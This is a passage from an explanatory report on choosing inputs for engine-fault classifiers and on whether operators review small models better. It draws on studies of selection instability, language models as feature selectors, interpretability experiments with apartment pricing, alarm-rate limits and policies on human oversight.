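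Some filters drop inputs that have nearly the same value in every case. Gill, Haneef K and Kumar (2026) warn in *LLM-FS* that these filters can discard rare but very informative inputs. A wrapper that counts errors can discard them too, because an input that helps in only five of 5,000 cases can prevent at most five errors.

Something similar nearly happened in the engine study, although drifts made up a sixth of the signals. The indicator that best separated drifts from jumps was last in the list of 23, so a limit of 20 indicators would have excluded it.

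Class weights are one remedy. *MarkerScout* (2026), which describes a program that looks for signs of disease, uses them in two of its five selection methods. In the table, weighting moves the perfect detector far ahead, but it also moves the useless indicator ahead of the weak one, because each of the five rare cases now counts as much as several hundred others. If each of the 810 indicators were positive at random half the time, about 50 of them would give the same result in all five rare cases. An expert would need to check whether the top-ranked indicators make physical sense.

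Engineers can also reserve places on the list for each fault. *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2026) does this for hospital decisions, using a separate model with its own inputs for each action a doctor might take. It chooses inputs by AUC, which does not depend on how common the action is. The perfect detector of the rare fault would have an AUC of 1, and the weak indicator of the common fault would have 0.6. The drawback is that the list can get long, since reserving three indicators for each of 20 faults would take 60 places.

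### Different data, different survivors

Which inputs are selected often depends on which cases happen to be in the training data. In an early example that Breiman retells, a doctor at Stanford reduced the 19 inputs in the hepatitis records to four and estimated an error of about 20 percent. Breiman's logistic regression on all 19 inputs had an error of 17.4 percent, so using only four seems to have raised the error by two or three points, though the two figures come from separate analyses.

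The statisticians Diaconis and Efron then drew 500 random resamples of the patients and ran a similar selection on each. None of the four inputs was selected in more than 60 percent of the resamples. They concluded that nobody should take the original four too seriously.

Breiman traced the instability to inputs 12 and 17, the two near-duplicates that had stood out in the random forest. Once a selection includes one, the other adds little. Each therefore appears in fewer than half of the lists, but the information they share is selected fairly consistently, since one or the other appears in seven of the ten lists that Diaconis and Efron printed.

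Recent studies have found the same problem with newer methods. In one analysis of patient survival, the lasso, which uses the same kind of penalty as RuleFit, selected four genes. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) repeated the selection on 500 resamples. Only one of the four genes still had an effect clearly different from zero, and several genes outside the original list were repeatedly selected.

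The amount of instability depends on the method. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) chose 100 diagnosis codes to predict opioid addiction and compared the lists from different resamples of the data. Two lists shared about 82 codes on average with the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, and about 99 with the most stable method. Stability alone does not make a list good, since a method that always chose the first 100 codes alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

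Stability selection repeats input selection on many resamples of the data and keeps only the inputs that are chosen often enough. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) uses a default threshold of 70 percent and cautions that an excluded input may still be informative. In the hepatitis data, neither input 12 nor input 17 would reach 70 percent, so the rule would discard both and lose most of the useful information. An engineer can avoid this by grouping near-copies first and counting how often each group appears.

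Another way to reduce instability is to run many searches, each over a random subset of the inputs, and average the results. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, this gives steadier results than a single search. But the averaged model uses every input that any of the searches chose, so the operator no longer has a short list.

### Random inputs and the meaning of the survivors

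If many different lists of inputs work, a random one might work too. Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025) tested this in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, using 30 datasets, most of which contain measurements of more than 20,000 genes. They trained random forests on small random subsets of the inputs, often less than 1 percent of them, and report that these forests matched or beat those trained on all the inputs on 28 datasets.

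In this comparison, a random subset of the inputs matches the full set if its AUC is within 5 percent of the full set's. Random subsets did at least as well as the full set on 15 datasets, came within 2 percent on six more, and came within 5 percent on another seven.

Careful selection still helps when the list of inputs has to be short. On leukaemia data, a published selection of 51 genes gave 98.6 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for 51 random genes. On lung data, five selected genes gave 67.9 percent and five random ones 58.6 percent. Neekhra and colleagues closed much of this gap by combining several models that each used different random genes, but an operator would then once again have to review an ensemble.

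Random subsets work when many inputs carry similar information. They would be a poor choice for rare faults, because a random set of 20 of the 810 indicators has only a 2.5 percent chance of including any particular one.

These results and the hepatitis example suggest that people should be careful when interpreting the selected inputs. A selected list can show that its inputs are enough for a certain accuracy, but not that the discarded ones are irrelevant. If core speed is missing from the list, an engineer should not conclude that it is unrelated to the fault, because exhaust temperature may have taken its place. Neekhra and colleagues likewise want laboratory tests before anyone treats a selected gene as a cause of disease.

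A discarded substitute can also serve as a backup. If exhaust temperature and core speed reveal the same fault, a model that uses both may still detect it when the temperature sensor fails, while a model that kept only temperature would miss it. Near-copies from the same sensor don't offer this protection because they fail together.

### Why selection makes a model overconfident

Among thousands of inputs, some will match the class in the training data by chance. Selection tends to keep these inputs, and a model trained on the same data then relies on the match as if it were real.

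Li, Zhang and Neal (2007), in *A Method for Avoiding Bias from Feature Selection*, measured the effect on simulated data with 10,000 binary inputs and 200 training cases. They kept the ten inputs most correlated with the class and fitted a naive Bayes model. The model gave 199 of the 2,000 test cases a probability above 90 percent of being positive. Their average predicted probability was 94 percent, but only 67 percent were positive. With all 10,000 inputs, the cases above 90 percent had an average predicted probability of 99.4 percent, and 99.8 percent of them were positive.

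Their correction keeps the same ten inputs but also takes into account that the other 9,990 were only weakly correlated with the class. This implies that strong inputs are rare in these data, so the model should rely less on the ten that look strong. After the correction, no test case had a predicted probability above 90 percent. Among cases with predicted probabilities between 70 and 80 percent, the average prediction was 73 percent, and 74 percent of the cases were positive.

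The correction barely changed the number of errors, because most cases stayed on the same side of 50 percent. On samples of colon tissue, the error rate was 19.4 percent without it and 18.2 percent with it. The probabilities matter more when the alarm threshold is not 50 percent. If a missed fault costs far more than an inspection, an engine maker may want an alarm at 10 percent, and a model that wrongly gives a probability of 4 percent would not trigger it.

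Snecma's small models probably had little of this bias, since their accuracy hardly fell on the test signals. Real faults are scarcer than simulated ones, so the bias could be larger with real data. To correct for it, engineers need to record how many inputs they discarded and by what rule. They also need to select the inputs without using the test cases, or the measured accuracy will be too high as well.

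### Language models as selectors

A language model can use information that statistical methods ignore, such as what an input's name means. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) tested this on six datasets with 13 to 80 inputs. The language models received the inputs' names and summary statistics but no individual cases.

Statistical methods usually chose inputs better than language models did. With about a third of the inputs, mRMR led to a mean AUC of 0.872 on the classification tasks, and a ranking from boosted trees led to 0.890. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 0.799 after Memar and colleagues trained it for the task. The larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.878 without such training, but it kept 61 percent of the inputs.

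Column names helped mainly when the task was to predict a number. On data about Parkinson's disease, R² was 0.712 with the real names and 0.296 with anonymous ones. But when Memar and colleagues attached the names in a house-price dataset to the wrong columns, R² fell from 0.886 to 0.542 because the language model still relied on the names.

Gill and colleagues asked language models to score 2,381 inputs for detecting malicious software, then trained random forests on the top 341. Their prompts also included each input's average for harmful and harmless files.

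| Who or what chose the 341 inputs | Accuracy of the random forest |
|---|---|
| Best statistical method (importance in an ensemble of trees) | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% |
| Random choice | 94.0% |
| Mutual information | 93.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% |

GPT-4o did almost as well as the best statistical method, while GPT-5-mini did worse than chance. A software problem may partly explain GPT-5-mini's result. Its accuracy is exactly the same as Gemini-2.5-pro's with all four types of classifier, which suggests that both models ended up with the same inputs. This could have happened if many answers were unreadable, because the software gives an input a neutral score whenever it can't read the language model's answer, though Gill and colleagues say that such answers were rare.

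Language models can also be inconsistent when selecting inputs. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prompted them to identify which personal attributes best predict a person's answer to a survey question. Llama-3.3-70B selected the same attribute as most important in 58 percent of runs, and smaller models were less consistent.

Combining a language model's judgement with data looks more promising. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a language model rates the clinical importance of each input from 1 to 5. The ratings set the initial probability that each input matters, which is then updated with the patient data. This lowered the test error in all five patient groups under one statistical method and in four under another. *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026) also reports worse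 results without the language model. Most of the language models in these studies are well behind the best current ones, which may choose inputs better.

An engine maker could use such ratings to reserve places for indicators of rare faults, because knowledge of how a fault develops does not depend on how often it appears in the training data. The ratings would be less useful for choosing among Snecma's near-identical indicators. Many of these differ only in settings such as window length, so it is hard to tell from their names which one works best.

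## Whether people review small models better

Rabenoro and colleagues accepted a less accurate classifier because they expected operators to catch some of its errors. Operators would have to correct about 40 percent of the small model's errors for it to match the forest on set A, even if they never overturned a correct diagnosis, and real reviewers do overturn some. If operators corrected half of the errors but overturned more than about 1.2 percent of the 4,455 correct diagnoses, the small model would still be less accurate than the forest.

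Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments that bear on whether operators could do this.

### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants used a model to help estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway.

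The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of its inputs. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw a version with all eight. Half the participants with each version could see the weights, and the other half saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

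The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments with known prices, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for the first ten new apartments, which were ordinary.

| What participants saw | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
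|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, visible weights | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden weights | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden weights | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the model's output much better when it had fewer inputs and they could see its weights than with any other version. Participants who saw eight weights predicted it less accurately than those who saw none, and cutting the inputs without showing the weights helped only a little.

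Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its prediction. They deviated from the predictions of the small, visible model about as much as from those of the large, hidden one. The accuracy of their final estimates was also similar in all four groups, differing by at most $16,000 on apartments that cost $1.2 million on average. Having any model at all made a much larger difference, reducing the average error by at least $83,000.

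The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected visible weights to help people catch the mistake. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a real sale price. People without a model came closest to it, followed by people with hidden weights and then people with visible weights.

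A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave nearly the same results, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance or a reaction to Manhattan prices.

### Why people missed the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is information overload. The weights and calculations on the screen may have distracted people from the apartment, so they overlooked its unusual number of bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who could see the weights guessed the model's inflated price more accurately, and their guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

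In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their estimates afterwards. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The small, visible model again had no more influence than the large, hidden one. But seeing a model's weights no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

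The fourth experiment separated the two explanations. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. The table shows the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms. A lower estimate means that people corrected more of the model's error.

| | Visible weights | Hidden weights |
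|---|---|---|
| No message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Message about the unusual layout | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Without the message, visible weights still made people worse at correcting the price, so anchoring on their own guess cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, the difference disappeared. This fits the overload account, but the model had only two weights to read, and the researchers did not record what people looked at or why they chose a price. People may instead trust a calculation more when they can see it, until a warning gives them a reason to doubt it.

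The participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, while Snecma's operators are specialists who may spot an odd pattern at once. But expertise might not solve the problem. Most adults know that three bathrooms are strange in a one-bedroom apartment, so the participants probably missed this from lack of attention rather than lack of knowledge.

The experiments suggest some easy changes to an operator's screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them. Engine software could flag any combination of indicators that rarely or never occurred in the training data. For example, if 12 of Snecma's 13 near-identical tests were positive and the loosest one was negative, the operator should probably suspect the data before reading the diagnosis.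 Such warnings work equally well with a random forest, so they weaken the case for giving up accuracy.

### How many findings a person can use

The lower of the two limits that Rabenoro and colleagues set is 20 indicators. Research on experts who work without a model suggests that even 20 may be more than people can use well.

In his 1973 talk *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. He used it as an example of how people depart from the way they intend to make decisions. The handicappers chose the five facts they would most want to know from a list of 88 about each horse's past races, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They predicted the leading finishers in 40 past races with each number of facts.

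According to the talk excerpt in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), eight handicappers were on average as accurate with five facts as with 40. With more facts, three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. They also changed their rankings more often when they judged the same race twice with more facts.

The study had only eight handicappers, so it cannot establish a limit of five facts. They also had to combine the facts in their heads, whereas a naive Bayes classifier combines the indicators for the operator. The handicappers picked their own five facts, while software picked Snecma's 23 indicators. But the rise in their confidence is a warning for engine monitoring, where 13 near-identical indicators could have the same effect on an operator.

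The kind of information matters as well as the amount. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) asked people to apply short sets of rules about which foods or medicines to recommend to imaginary aliens. Because the aliens were imaginary, participants had to rely on the rules rather than prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and made them more complex in several ways. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed a practice test and did not take very long breaks.

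| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more appearance of the same input | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, compatible with no effect |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "windy and either cold or wet". Each new concept slowed readers five to six times as much as an extra line did. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules named the concept and defined it separately. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably made them slower instead of less accurate, but an operator with a queue of alarms may not have time to slow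 down.

A simple count of indicators is therefore misleading. "The U test finds a change in three of five neighbouring windows" is one indicator, but anyone who has not learned it must also understand a new concept. If 23 indicators each took six seconds, an operator would need more than two minutes just to interpret them. This extrapolation is rough because the experiment tested at most five concepts, and trained operators would already know the definitions.

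People had the most trouble judging whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact about the alien changed. In the experiment on rule length, this took them 14 to 21 seconds longer than working out a recommendation from scratch, and their odds of answering correctly were four to six times lower. An operator who discovers that a sensor is loose faces the same question. The software should calculate the answer and show it, even if the calculation is easy, as it is with naive Bayes.

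The form of a readable model also affects how well people use it. Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students similar questions about a decision tree and a rule list, and the students answered more accurately with the tree. In an earlier study, cited by Lage and colleagues, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people were faster and more accurate with unordered rules than with a rule list. Both comparisons were made by developers of the format that did better, but they are still a reason to be cautious about rule lists like the one CORELS found.

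### What control rooms can teach

Control rooms in refineries and power stations have explicit limits on how many alarms an operator should get. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives the targets from two widely used documents, the ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide (since published in a new edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems*, 2024). In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes about that long to assess the situation, act and see whether the action has worked. During an upset, there should be at most ten alarms in any ten minutes.

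Many plants have been far above these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes Louisiana State University's tests of how people handle different alarm rates on a pipeline simulator. Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but slowed down at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms, that is about 13 minutes of work every ten minutes, and a queue began to form. The operators kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on minor ones.

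The study concluded that the published limits are conservative, although the operators in the test had no other duties. Professionals and students performed about equally well at 10 alarms per 10 minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast.

These limits are for separate alarms, each of which may need action, so they don't show how many indicators an operator can read in one diagnosis. But the times give a rough sense of scale. If an operator needed 19 to 26 seconds to compare each indicator with the measurements, 23 indicators would take 7 to 10 minutes and 810 would take 4 to 6 hours. Checking 23 is therefore feasible for an occasional alarm but slow for a long queue.

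A model that is easier to review may still get less careful reviews if it raises more false alarms. In the earlier example of a fleet with 100,000 cases a year, the forest raised about 2,100 alarms and the small model about 6,100, and each set included 95 real faults. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 350 hours for the forest and 1,000 hours for the small model. One in 22 of the forest's alarms would be real, compared with one in 64 of the small model's. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many needless alarms stop believing them and make a habit of ignoring them.

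### Inputs that people misread

A short list of inputs is of little use if people do not understand them. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 inputs gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the social workers saw how much each input contributed. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the inputs, not from the type of model or explanation. One input read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse.

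People had chosen all of these inputs by hand and described them in ordinary words, so Snecma's assumption that expert-designed indicators are easy to understand needs testing too. Specialists in other fields often wanted the original data. Security analysts found the relevant parts of network logs more useful than the summaries a model used to detect attacks. Six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found some averages and other summaries harder to interpret than the signals they were calculated from. A yes-or-no engine indicator is also a summary, so an operator should be able to open the graph it is based on.

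People can also understand what an input is but be wrong about how much it matters. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, an algorithm chooses which test results a doctor sees, and the doctor combines them according to his or her own beliefs. The true outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results, all on the same scale. If a test has a true weight of a and the doctor gives it a weight of h, its contribution to the average squared error is:

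- (a − h)² if the doctor sees the result
- a² if the doctor does not

Their example has three tests. The doctor greatly overestimates the first, is right about the second and slightly overestimates the third.

| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

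Hiding the first test and showing the other two gives the lowest total error, 0.0925, even though the first test is the most informative. The error is 0.2525 if the doctor sees all three tests and 0.14 if the doctor sees none. The two formulas imply that hiding a test helps only when the doctor gives it more than twice its true weight or thinks it points in the wrong direction.

The answer can change if the doctor learns from experience. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests produces an error of 0.2525 on the first patient and none after that. Hiding the first test produces an error of 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on each later one, because the doctor never learns that test's weight. Showing all three has the lower total error from the third patient on. Noti and colleagues prove that the more weight the algorithm gives to future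 decisions, the more informative the tests it should choose.

Engine operators get few chances to learn this way, because real faults are rare and a repair can hide whether the alarm was right, so it makes sense to favour indicators they already interpret correctly, or training on simulated cases with immediate feedback. Snecma's decision to replace p-values with a yes or no follows the same logic.

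The analysis assumes that the algorithm has access to both the true weights and the doctor's beliefs, although Noti and colleagues also examine what happens when its estimates are wrong. It also assumes that the doctor combines the inputs. A naive Bayes classifier combines them itself, and the operator can see its weights, so mistaken beliefs do harm mainly when the operator overrules it.

### Reviewing before use

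Some critics doubt that human review works with any kind of model. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking the policies expect. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse, because they make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and that the public should be able to review that evidence.

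The apartment experiments support this criticism. Participants made the model's ordinary predictions worse, and those who could see how it worked were often less able to catch its large mistakes. Green's argument implies that Snecma should measure how many errors its engine-monitoring operators correct and how many they introduce before relying on them to make up for a less accurate model.

But the same experiments show that a readable model is useful to its designers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that the model would price badly. They saw from its weights that it added far too much to the price for an extra bathroom, whatever the apartment's size, so they designed a small apartment with three bathrooms. The participants were shown the same weights and missed the problem. They had to price one apartment after another, while the researchers had time and were looking for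 a weakness.

The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in the same way. Bastani and colleagues add that some systems, such as those that price products, make too many decisions for an expert to check each one, so the expert has to find problems in the model beforehand. An auditor who has several weeks for this kind of review could study an additive model with 56 curves and maps, which is too long for an operator to read in a few minutes but loses much less accuracy than a very short formula.

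A language model could help with that work and read far more conditions than a person can. Some of its findings would be easy to check. If it reported that a model overprices small apartments with many bathrooms, an engineer could run the model on a few such apartments. A report that it had found nothing wrong would be harder to trust. The engineer could plant known errors in copies of the model and count how many the language model finds, but the language model might still miss kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

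Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't require the models to be small. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act leaves such requirements for aircraft largely to aviation law.

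For tools without formal qualification, EASA proposes the stricter condition that people fully and independently verify the outputs. An operator who reads the model's diagnosis before looking for supporting evidence is hardly verifying it independently. The third apartment experiment suggests it would be better for the operator to examine the measurements and record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. This takes longer, but it works as well with a random forest as with a model of 23 indicators.
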